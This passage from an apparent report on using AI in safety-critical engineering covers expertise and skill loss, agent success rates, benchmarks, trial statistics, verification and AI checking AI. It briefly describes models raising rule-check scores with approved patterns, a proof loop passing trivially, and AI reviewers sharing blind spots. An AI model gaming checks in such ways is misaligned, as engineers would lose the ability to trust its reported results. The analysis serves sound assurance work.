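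Expertise also mattered when things went wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. But most of the benefit came from reaching an intermediate level. Intermediates and experts differed by at most about five percentage points in verified success, and both groups reached at least partial success in about 80% of troubled sessions.

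The ratings of expertise and success rely partly on the same evidence. A user who asks the agent to run tests looks more expert, and passing tests also count as evidence of success, so such a user could score higher on both without knowing more about the subject. This may exaggerate the value of expertise in the study, and Anthropic's comparisons of similar cases don't remove the problem.

The bigger concern for safety-critical work is that the study may have missed a gap between intermediates and experts. Anthropic couldn't see what happened to the code afterwards, so a session that ended with passing tests and a dangerous hidden fault would count as a success. Suppose experts notice nine in ten such faults and intermediates five in ten. Intermediates would let through five times as many, yet the two groups would score almost the same in the study. Nobody has measured how large the real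 difference is.

The gap is therefore probably also small on tasks whose errors show up quickly, such as the build script for the brake controller. A competent engineer with two years' experience can supervise an AI on that script, which frees a veteran for other work. But we cannot assume the gap is small for the hazard analysis, where the expert's main job is to notice what is missing and no test will show whether she has.

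### How AI can wear expertise away

Experienced engineers learned much of what they know from routine work, such as writing unit tests, checking other people's calculations and spending whole days tracing a fault to a loose wire. These tasks have the lowest harm grades, so a careful team will delegate them to AI first. Even if each of those decisions is right on its own, together they can be a mistake if in ten years nobody on the team has had enough practice to do a hazard analysis.

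In January 2026, Anthropic also published *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial of learning with AI. Its researchers, Shen and Tamkin, recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them had to write two short programs with Trio, and a random half could use an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

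The people who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had worked by hand. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which engineers need to find an AI's mistakes. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The group without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them, which Shen and Tamkin think helped them learn.

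Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who let it write the code or fix their errors averaged below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations, or questioned it about code it had written, averaged 65% or more. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these styles, so the keener learners may simply have asked more questions, and some of the groups had only two or three members. An agent that does the whole job leaves people even less to practise, but the trial covered only a single session with a chat assistant, so it can't show what happens over months.

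Experienced people may also lose some of their skill when they use AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before they started using AI and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so differences in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

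Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls well, even those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of where the aircraft was and recognising that an instrument had failed. If engineering is similar, an engineer who has supervised AI for five years might still write good code but be slower to notice that a result makes no sense.

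### Keeping the skill alive

The remedy that takes the least effort is to keep some routine work for people who need the practice. Suppose a brake controller team needs 400 unit tests a year and an AI could write them all. If junior engineers write 40 by hand, at two hours each, this takes 80 hours, or about two working weeks for one person. The team should record this time as training, not as a failure to use AI. For the other 360, they can ask the AI to explain its choices, which at least resembles what the better learners did in the trial.

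Experienced engineers also need practice. They can write their own list of hazards before they look at the AI's, which keeps them thinking about the problem, and then compare the two to see what each omits. A team might do this for every hazard analysis and a few times a year for less important tasks.

Production work tends to leave little time for mentoring, so Ford's decision to free its veterans from daily production work may be the part of its programme most worth copying. For every task that stays with people, a manager should be able to name who does it now and who will do it next. The successor should sit in on reviews and then lead some of them while the veteran is still there to disagree. According to Poon, Ford's experienced engineers were gone before any handover to its AI tools was complete.

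Rosenholtz suspects that Ford brought the veterans back only until they have trained their replacements, including AI. Ford says the aim is to teach the next generation. If Rosenholtz is right, the plan has a weakness, because a tool that learns from the veterans learns about past failures, while new suppliers and parts keep causing new ones. Someone at Ford now knows why those seats reclined, for example, and the next person to choose a seat motor will need that information.

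## Measuring how reliably AI does a particular task

A team that knows what its engineers contribute to a task still has to find out how often an AI gets that task right. Published scores give only a rough idea, because an AI can be reliable at one task and poor at another that looks similar. Some of the clearest evidence comes from OpenAI, which has tested its coding agents on its own researchers' work.

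### OpenAI's measurements of its own agents

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of task mattered more than its length. EconoTimes reported that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at coding for inference and serving (running a finished model and delivering its answers to users). A manager might easily have grouped both tasks under "looking after models" and delegated them together.

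Testing AI agents only on finding faults may also reveal little about how well they repair them. In just over three months, OpenAI's agents carried out more than 1,700 investigations into changes that had made ChatGPT slower. They found the cause in over 600 cases and proposed a fix in about 400, according to Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026). Of the fixes that OpenAI shipped, about 50 matched or drew on the agents' suggestions, and only about 15 were exactly what an agent had written. OpenAI's engineers call fixing the slowdown "the hard part". Fifteen out of 400 is not a success rate, since an engineer may pass over a sound fix for a neater one.

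OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how an AI classifier examined the agents' sessions and decided whether each task had succeeded. The company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The November figures used an updated method, so the details may have changed. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. In a hazard analysis, most outcomes would be uncertain because nobody can confirm that the list of hazards is complete.

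The figures also depend on what people choose to delegate. Suppose a lab's agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, and 39% of the delegated tasks are monitoring. The overall success rate is then 46%. If researchers learn what the agents are good at and raise the monitoring share to 70%, the overall rate becomes 63%, although the agents have not improved. The overall rate can also fall while agents improve, if researchers start to trust them with harder work. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegated, so nobody can tell how much of the rise from 23% to 46% came from better models.

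The word "unaided" also matters. In the September report, which covered the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of those interventions may have been trivial, and others may have rescued the task. A team that plans to let an agent work unattended should count every rescue as a failure.

Anthropic assessed that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" here means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the 26% isn't comparable to OpenAI's 46%.

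### What benchmarks leave out

FrontierCode, made by the coding company Cognition, is one of the more demanding tests of AI-written code. More than 20 maintainers of open-source software, who decide which changes their projects accept, wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution scores zero if it has any fault that would make the maintainer reject it. Otherwise it earns marks for qualities such as correctness, test quality and style.

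Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), at 45.5%. Anthropic has since reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The success rate, meaning the share of solutions that are acceptable, must be at least as high as the score, because an unacceptable solution earns nothing and an acceptable one can earn less than full marks.

The benchmark's versions show how poorly scores carry over to slightly different work. On version 1.1, eight models scored between 43.9% and 54.6%. On version 2.0, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria, the same models scored between 17.7% and 45.5%. Some also changed rank. SWE-2 scored 2.4 points higher than Grok 4.7 on version 1.1 but 4.7 points lower on version 2.0.

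Cognition also grades "thoroughness", which is close to what safety engineers worry about. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. But the maintainers were judging whether they would accept a change to their own project, not whether a rare fault could injure someone. A FrontierCode score doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes were dangerous, or whether its code would follow a carmaker's coding rules.

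METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its "50% time horizon", the time a person would need for software tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). The horizon has reached about a working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

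Succeeding half the time is a very low standard for safety work, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. By METR's figures, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%. If the same curve continued, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds.

The 20-second figure is only rough because the calculation assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take a human between 2 and 30 minutes. A team therefore can't assume that a three-minute task is much safer to delegate than a half-hour one.

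The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend may be more useful to a safety team than the horizons. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold in a year, so a team's own measurements will soon be out of date.

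METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covers work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. It also reports that models were "clearly below the bar" a year ago and that newer ones such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar". These statements are hard to reconcile, but the models were clearly weaker at this task than at coding. The result is probably a better guide to hazard analysis than the time horizon is, because designing evaluations and analysing hazards both involve thinking of what could go wrong when no program can confirm the answer.

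### Experiments on safety engineering

Researchers have also tested AI directly on safety engineering, though in smaller experiments and mostly with older models. Several of these experiments involve failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers make a table of the ways each part can fail and the causes and effects of each failure.

*An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) shows how much such a table can add. A language model wrote reports on aircraft engine faults with and without knowledge from an FMEA. The reports covered 34.3% of the causal chains (the steps that connect a fault with its causes and effects) without this knowledge and 70.6% with it. The paper concludes that the model's own knowledge could not systematically cover these specialised chains.

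The incomplete reports would have been hard to spot. With or without the FMEA knowledge, more than 94% of the conclusions agreed with the program that had diagnosed the fault, and the sensor evidence was over 90% consistent. An engineer who checked only what a report contained would have found little wrong with one that left out two-thirds of the causal chains, and even the better reports left out about three in ten.

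Engineers usually score each row of an FMEA for how severe the failure would be, how often it might occur and how easily someone could detect it. A 2025 review, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, found that language models speed up the writing and suggest new failures but score them inconsistently. This fits with *SAFARI*, in which models often graded car hazards too low. It seems reasonable to let an AI propose extra rows and leave the scores to engineers.

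Results seem better for STPA, a method for finding harm caused by bad interactions between working parts. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that language models completed parts of the analysis with high accuracy. They tested their software on analyses that engineers and researchers had already done. This accuracy is hard to interpret if the experts' analyses are the answer key, because the AI would get no credit for finding a real hazard the experts overlooked and lose no points for missing one they also missed.

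AI-written documents can also resemble experts' work without being as good. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared systems-engineering documents, such as sets of requirements, written by three language models with experts' versions. A program that measures text similarity rated some of the AI versions very close to the experts'. But when the researchers read the best set, they found requirements fixed too early, unsupported estimates and overspecification. An AI might, for instance, specify exactly how accurate a brake pedal sensor must be before anyone has chosen the type of sensor, and a reviewer could easily mistake that precision for expertise.

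*Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) compared AI models with seven human experts on security risk analysis, rather than safety. A general-purpose model classified 47% of the cases correctly in less than a minute and did worse than the experts. A version with extra training on a small set of similar cases was faster than the experts and beat six of the seven on every measure of accuracy. The general model's score is out of date, but the experts' results are still useful. The expert who made the most errors, 14, did better than a colleague once the researchers weighted errors by severity. More experienced experts made less severe errors. A team that only counts errors could therefore choose a person or AI that makes fewer errors but more dangerous ones.

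These experiments measured accuracy, coverage or resemblance. They provide much less information about which hazards experts missed and AI found, which a team most needs to know before it combines the two. People miss things too. While Cognition was auditing its benchmark, an agent found a security vulnerability in code that a project had already accepted. A team will have to run a trial to learn what its own engineers and its own AI each overlook.

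### How many clean trials a team needs

An AI that fails one time in ten would still get 20 out of 20 past tasks right about 12% of the time, so a team that delegates because of a perfect score could be relying on an AI with that failure rate.

Suppose an AI completes *n* independent trials of a task without failing. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5% is called the 95% upper bound, and is usually treated as the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible. When *n* is large, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is known as the rule of three.

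| Trials, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To show that an AI's failure rate is below 1 in 100, a team needs 299 trials with no failures or 473 trials with one failure. The team should choose the number of trials before it starts testing. 299 may be a poor choice, because an AI that really fails one time in 300 easily meets the requirement but has only a 37% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

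Teams can also overestimate an AI's reliability by repeating a test until it passes. Improving the instructions after a failure and rerunning the test is sensible, but the count of trials has to restart from zero, and the team should record how many attempts it made. An AI that fails one time in 100 has a 5% chance of passing a 299-trial test by luck. If the team makes ten attempts with fresh cases and the changes to the instructions make no difference, the chance that it passes at least once is 40%.

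The rule of three also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble the work the AI will do. Running one brake calculation 299 times shows only that the AI can do that calculation. If 299 calculations all come from the same three cars, they may share features that make them easy, and they are weaker evidence than 299 independent trials.

A team can collect several hundred cases of a task like writing unit tests, but hazard analyses are too rare for that. A team that does 12 a year and finds nothing wrong with any of the AI's versions can claim only that the failure rate is probably below 22%. It could count individual hazards instead, but hazards in the same analysis aren't independent, because one misunderstanding of the system can cause the AI to miss several of them.

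### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Safety targets can require failure rates far below 1 in 1,000. Aviation's strictest target is one failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets it would take three billion hours without a failure, which is 34 years even with 10,000 copies running day and night.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the possible ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One was to record how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs and project the trend forward. They found this would also require an impractical amount of testing to reach such low rates.

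Another approach was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and choose the output by vote. If two versions each fail one time in 100,000 and their failures are independent, both should fail together one time in ten billion. But programmers find the same things difficult and make similar mistakes, and in earlier experiments versions had failed together more often than chance would predict. Showing that failures are independent at such low rates would take as much testing as showing the low rate directly. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

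Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, and their reasoning shows how little a clean record proves. Someone with no idea of an AI's failure rate might start by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. On that assumption, after 299 clean trials, the chance that the next 300 will also be clean is exactly one half. Good evidence from elsewhere, such as a long record with very similar work, would justify more confidence, but someone has to produce it.

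The same arithmetic applies to an AI doing engineering tasks as to software in operation. If one AI writes code and another reviews it, the team can't simply multiply their error rates, because both may misread the same ambiguous requirement. To show by testing that the pair lets through fewer than one dangerous error in a million trials, the team would need about three million trials with no dangerous errors.

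A trial is still worth running because it can show, often within a day, that an AI is too unreliable, and it can establish moderate error rates such as 1 in 100. To establish much lower rates, the team needs other evidence, such as a proof about the code or a check that catches the AI's errors.

### Designing a local trial

A team should test the whole setup it plans to use, including the model version, the instructions, the files the AI can read and the tools it can operate. Before the trial, the team should write down what counts as a failure and how serious each kind would be. Otherwise people will tend to excuse errors once they have seen them.

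The easiest way to begin is to test the AI on past tasks with known answers. For a brake controller, the team might ask the AI to write tests for old requirements or identify the hazards in an early design. The team should choose cases at random from the records, because the ones people remember are unusual. It must also remove anything written later, or the AI may find the answer in a failure report.

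The known answers need checking as well. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, partly because Cognition's reviews kept finding subtle problems in the originals. At 40 hours per case, preparing 299 cases this carefully would take nearly 12,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. A team can manage that many cases only if it can check each answer quickly.

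Past tasks may contain few serious faults, so the team should also plant some. One engineer could take a correct brake specification, change the coldest test temperature from −40 °C to −10 °C and see whether the AI flags the change. Some specifications should have no planted fault, since an AI that flags everything would find all the faults and still be useless. A different engineer should score the results. Planted faults tend to be simpler than real ones, so finding 19 out of 20 doesn't mean the AI would find 95% of the faults in real work.

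The next step is to have the AI do the task in parallel with the engineers on current projects. The engineers work as usual, without seeing the AI's version, and only their work goes into the product. Someone who doesn't know which version is which then compares the two. This takes extra time, but it tests the AI on new parts, unclear instructions and missing files, which old cases often don't include.

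Parallel work also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both the engineers and the AI missed. Say the engineers list 40 hazards and the AI lists 30, all of them real, and 24 appear on both lists. The AI found 24 of the engineers' 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the hazards that exist, the total is 30 divided by 0.6, which is 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method relies on the AI being as likely to find a hazard the engineers missed as one they found. Both will often miss an obscure hazard, so the real number missing is probably higher than four. The 22 hazards that appear on only one list are worth studying individually, because they show what the engineers and the AI each tend to overlook.

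The team should repeat the trial when the model changes or when the instructions, files or tools change significantly. A new model may be better on average and still fail at something the old one did well. Such changes are easy to miss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* includes among its hazards rules that change between runs and a mix-up over which model version produced which output. The team should therefore record the exact version and settings with every result, and ask its supplier for notice of updates.

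Repeating the test takes less work with a stored set of cases, and the team can start with the ones that earlier models failed. But if engineers keep adjusting the instructions until the AI passes those cases, the score will rise faster than the AI's real reliability. The team should keep some cases unused until the final test, then replace them with new ones from recent projects. Until the new version passes, the team can keep using the old one if it is still available, or give the task back to an engineer.

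## Checking AI output with tests, proofs and simulation

Trials can't establish very low error rates, so a team depends on its checks to catch the remaining errors. Tests, static analysis, proofs and simulation catch different errors, but each compares the work with something written earlier, such as a requirement or a map. If that reference is wrong, faulty work can pass every check.

### Tests

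A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Suppose some code must keep brake pressure at or below 180 bar. A test that requests 200 bar and gets 180 shows that the limit works for that request, but not what happens when a faulty sensor sends a negative number.

A test also needs a correct expected answer, and an AI may take that answer from the code it is testing. If a programmer has typed 810 instead of 180, the AI may write a test that expects 810. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) had models write tests for code with known bugs. Only about 3% of the tests exposed a bug by failing on the faulty version and passing on the corrected one. The share of bugs caught could be well above 3%, because one such test is enough to catch a bug. But the models wrote tests that confirmed the faulty behaviour much more often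 when they worked from the buggy code than when they worked from correct code.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that when tests are generated from faulty code, the share of the code they run is a poor predictor of whether they catch the bug.

Giving the AI a written description of what the code should do helps somewhat, but the AI-written tests in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) still caught at most about 30% of the faults in AI-written code. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), AI-written tests caught 69% of 29 real bugs, while human-written tests caught 17.2%. However, the AI had information about each bug, as it would when someone was fixing it, whereas the human tests were general-purpose. AI therefore seems well suited to writing tests that catch a known bug if it comes back, which is easier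 than finding an unknown one.

A team working on brake software can have the AI write tests from the requirement in a session where it cannot read the code. The team should then deliberately add faults to the code, such as an incorrect limit, and confirm that the tests fail.

### Static analysis and the AUMOVIO study

Static analysis examines code without running it. A simple tool searches the code for risky patterns. A more thorough one follows values through the program, so it can find a division by zero that no test has triggered. Neither kind can check whether a pressure limit in the code, such as 180 bar, is the right one.

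In October 2026, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues at Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier, published *Generation and Verification*, a study of an AI assistant for automotive code. The assistant has three tools: "generate" writes a function from its specification, "edit" changes existing code, and "verify" checks code against a set of rules. The AI can call any of them, but a developer can also run "verify" directly, even on code that a person wrote. The researchers wanted this because a model is a poor judge of whether its own code needs checking.

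They took more than 6,000 functions from AUMOVIO's production code, added the requirements that each must meet, and held back 822 of them for evaluation (574 in C and 248 in C++). Several models, all well behind today's best, then wrote their own versions of those 822. Simple pattern-searching programs counted how often each version broke rules inspired by the industry standards MISRA and AUTOSAR. The coding rules cover matters such as checking that data fits its storage, and the architecture rules cover how the parts of the software fit together. These are the average numbers of violations per function:

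| Who wrote the code | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, with instructions only | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 32B, with extra training | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 32B, with extra training on data without near-duplicates | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
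| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

The engineers' code has the worst C scores in the table, although it was already running in production vehicles. Better scores may not mean that the AI wrote safer C.

The scores don't support that conclusion, because functions score better on many of the C rules if they contain their own safety checks. For example, a C function often receives a pointer, which is the memory address of some data. Using an empty pointer may crash the program, so the rules require each function to test the pointer first. The models added such tests freely. The engineers often left them out because they knew another part of the program had already made sure the pointer was valid. The pattern checker could examine only the function itself, so it counted a missing test as a violation even when the pointer was safe.

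Extra guards take up memory and make it harder to work out how long the code will run. They can also do harm if nobody has thought about what happens when they trigger. For example, a guard that makes a brake function stop early might leave the previous brake command in force.

The models had another advantage because their instructions included the rules used to score their code, with examples that passed and failed. On C++, where the rules give more weight to AUMOVIO's own conventions, the engineers had the fewest coding violations. Zinovyeva and colleagues accept that a model can raise its score by producing approved patterns rather than safer code. They also report no compilation or test results, so the study doesn't show how many of the AI's functions worked.

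Nine AUMOVIO developers then tried the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. They rated it 3.89 out of 5 on average, but four used it daily and four rarely. One developer said the AI's code "always" followed the rules, five said "most of the time", two said "sometimes" and one said "never". Six of the eight who expressed a preference chose the models without extra training, some of which answered much faster.

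The study calls "verify" the most-used tool, but it got only four of the ten votes, and the other two tools got three each. All the answers were self-reported, and nobody recorded how much of the AI's code went into the product. Some developers in the pilot wanted to run the checker on human-written code as well, which is sensible because a fast pattern checker can catch careless mistakes before a more thorough tool runs.

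### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every input the specification allows, including the ones no tester thought of. Engineers state mathematically what the code must do, and a program called a verifier checks that the code always does it. For the brake code, a proof could show that the requested pressure never exceeds 180 bar, whatever the sensors send.

However, a function that always requests zero pressure also meets that specification, and a car that used it would have no working brakes. The specification needs a second clause stating how much pressure the driver must get. If the safe limit is actually 150 bar, the brakes can still be dangerous even with a valid proof, because the specification has the wrong limit.

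Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combined AI coding with three verifiers in a system called FORGE, which works in a loop:

1. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a control program from a list of requirements, using a restricted form of the language Java.
2. Conventional software translates the program into mathematical models.
3. The verifiers examine the models. Dafny checks that each step meets its stated conditions, FDR4 searches for situations in which the program would stop responding, and Isabelle proves properties of the model as a whole.
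4. If a verifier reports a failure, FORGE turns it into an instruction for correcting the Java, and the loop starts again.

The researchers tried the approach on control programs for a small ground robot, a robot that searches for gas leaks, and an underwater vehicle. All 15 runs produced a program that passed all three verifiers, and none needed more than three rounds. None of the 30 programs the AI wrote in a single attempt passed all three, but 11 of them did not compile. For a fairer comparison, the researchers let the AI correct compilation and translation errors but withheld the verifiers' results. All 15 of those runs ended with a program that failed at least one verifier.

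Using more than one verifier helped, because only Isabelle flagged that the gas-leak program had a final state with no defined action. The researchers also found that an early version of FORGE could pass without proving anything, because the property given to the verifiers was simply "true". They made the properties more demanding and added an audit to catch any trivial ones that remained.

These were small programs of 221 to 618 lines. A bigger limitation is that FORGE derives its models, and the conditions it checks, from the AI's own Java. If the robot is required to turn three metres from an obstacle and the AI writes one metre, the model will also contain one metre, and the proofs may still succeed. FORGE records which code implements each requirement, but this doesn't show that the code does so correctly. Wei and colleagues also haven't proved that the translation from Java preserves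 the program's meaning. They describe their results as a step towards certification, which would also require tool qualification and much else.

Proofs also rest on assumptions about the world, for example that a sensor always responds within ten milliseconds. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, recommends adding monitors that check a system against formal rules while it runs. A monitor in the car could compare the measured brake pressure with the limit and switch to a backup controller if the pressure went too high. A monitor works best as a last resort because it detects an error only after it occurs on the road.

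### Simulation before action on Mars

Simulation predicts what a physical system will do if it carries out a plan. It is especially valuable when nobody can reverse the action, as with driving a rover on Mars. A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to get there, so nobody can steer the rover live. In 2009, the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover completed the first AI-planned drives on another world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave Anthropic's Claude orbital images and slope data. Claude identified boulders, sand ripples and other hazards, and set waypoints for the rover. Before sending the commands to Mars, JPL's engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned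 Drive on Mars* (2026). The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

NASA stresses that the AI created the route without input from human route planners, but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. The engineers therefore made the final decision on a route the AI had drafted. The rover's drivers adjusted the route at one narrow corridor, where ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side.

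A simulation includes only the terrain somebody has put into it. If a patch of soft sand is missing from the map, the virtual rover will drive straight across it. So it helps to have a reviewer with a different source of information, such as the drivers, who have pictures from the ground.

Two successful drives are weak evidence of Claude's reliability. They are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%, by the calculation for trials without failures. JPL had better reasons to send the commands. It had simulated these particular routes, its drivers had reviewed them, and the rover could steer around obstacles between waypoints on its own.

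### Checks that fail silently

Most automatic checks are software, and they can fail without anyone noticing. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a platform that a healthcare practice uses for jobs such as scheduling and payroll. AI agents wrote it for an operator with no formal training in software engineering. She could not realistically check the code by reading it, so she approved the plan for each feature and tried the result in staging, a private copy of the system, before releasing it. Other agents reviewed the code and audited the system.

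Staging worked well for anything she could see. She could open a page or work through a scheduling task and judge whether it behaved as she wanted. The clearest failures were in parts of the system that she could not observe directly:

- Several backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running and raised no alarm.
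- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so missing checks disappeared from the total.
- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

The reporting fault would be easy to repeat on an engineering project. Suppose 100 tests should run every night, but ten never start and the other 90 pass. The report shows a pass rate of 100%, although ten of the tests produced no evidence.

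The operator said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." Her project checked its tests by deliberately recreating a fault and confirming that the test failed. A team can try out other checks in the same way, by restoring a backup onto an empty machine and opening the files, or by switching off an audit to see whether anyone gets an alert. It should also compare the number of results with the number it expected. A new monitor should be allowed to raise an alarm, but not to repair anything until it has a good record.

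Ferris and Bonilla compared the project's checks with four outside sources of security guidance and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. That is respectable for checks that were added mostly in response to failures, but it doesn't establish that the platform was secure. The evidence also comes from only one project, and the operator who described it had helped create its safeguards.

### How much a second check adds

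Suppose automatic tests miss 10% of errors and a reviewer also misses 10%. If the two are independent, the reviewer misses 10% of the errors that get past the tests, so together they miss 1% of all errors. But if the reviewer misses 60% of the errors that get past the tests, together they miss 6%. Out of 1,000 errors, 60 get through instead of 10, even though each check still misses only 10% on its own.

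Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this as a formula. If two checkers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When both miss rates are 10%, this comes to 1% + (9% × *ρ*). A correlation of zero gives the 1% above, and a correlation of about 0.56 gives the 6%.

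### When one AI checks another

Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations by having 15 models judge the same true and false claims, taking each model's verdict from both its written answer and its internal activity. One method of reading the internal activity gave an average correlation between two models' errors of 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 across families. At those correlations, two models that each miss 10% of errors would both miss 4.2% of them if they came from the same family and 3.3% if they came from different families. A checker from another family would therefore help, but the pair would still miss more than three times as many errors as two independent checkers.

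In the actual data, even that benefit almost disappeared. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another method of reading the models' internal activity, the figures were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. A model from a different family may share fewer of the first model's mistakes but make more of its own, so being made by a different company isn't enough reason to choose a model as a checker.

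More accurate models may not solve the problem. They make fewer errors, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are more alike, as are those of models from the same developer.

Experiments on software, which is closer to engineering than true-or-false claims are, have had similar results. Human-written versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs, as they did in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with 27 programmers and a missile-defence program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 versions on a million inputs, and at least two versions failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions used the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that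 contains them.

When Ron and colleagues let three versions vote on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. However, one bad version accounted for more than half of all the failures, and any two good versions can outvote it. Voting does not correct a mistake that two of the three versions share.

AI-written programs are even more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest input allowed, than on ordinary ones, and edge cases often matter most for safety. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found this in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and only 27% when one model had written all three.

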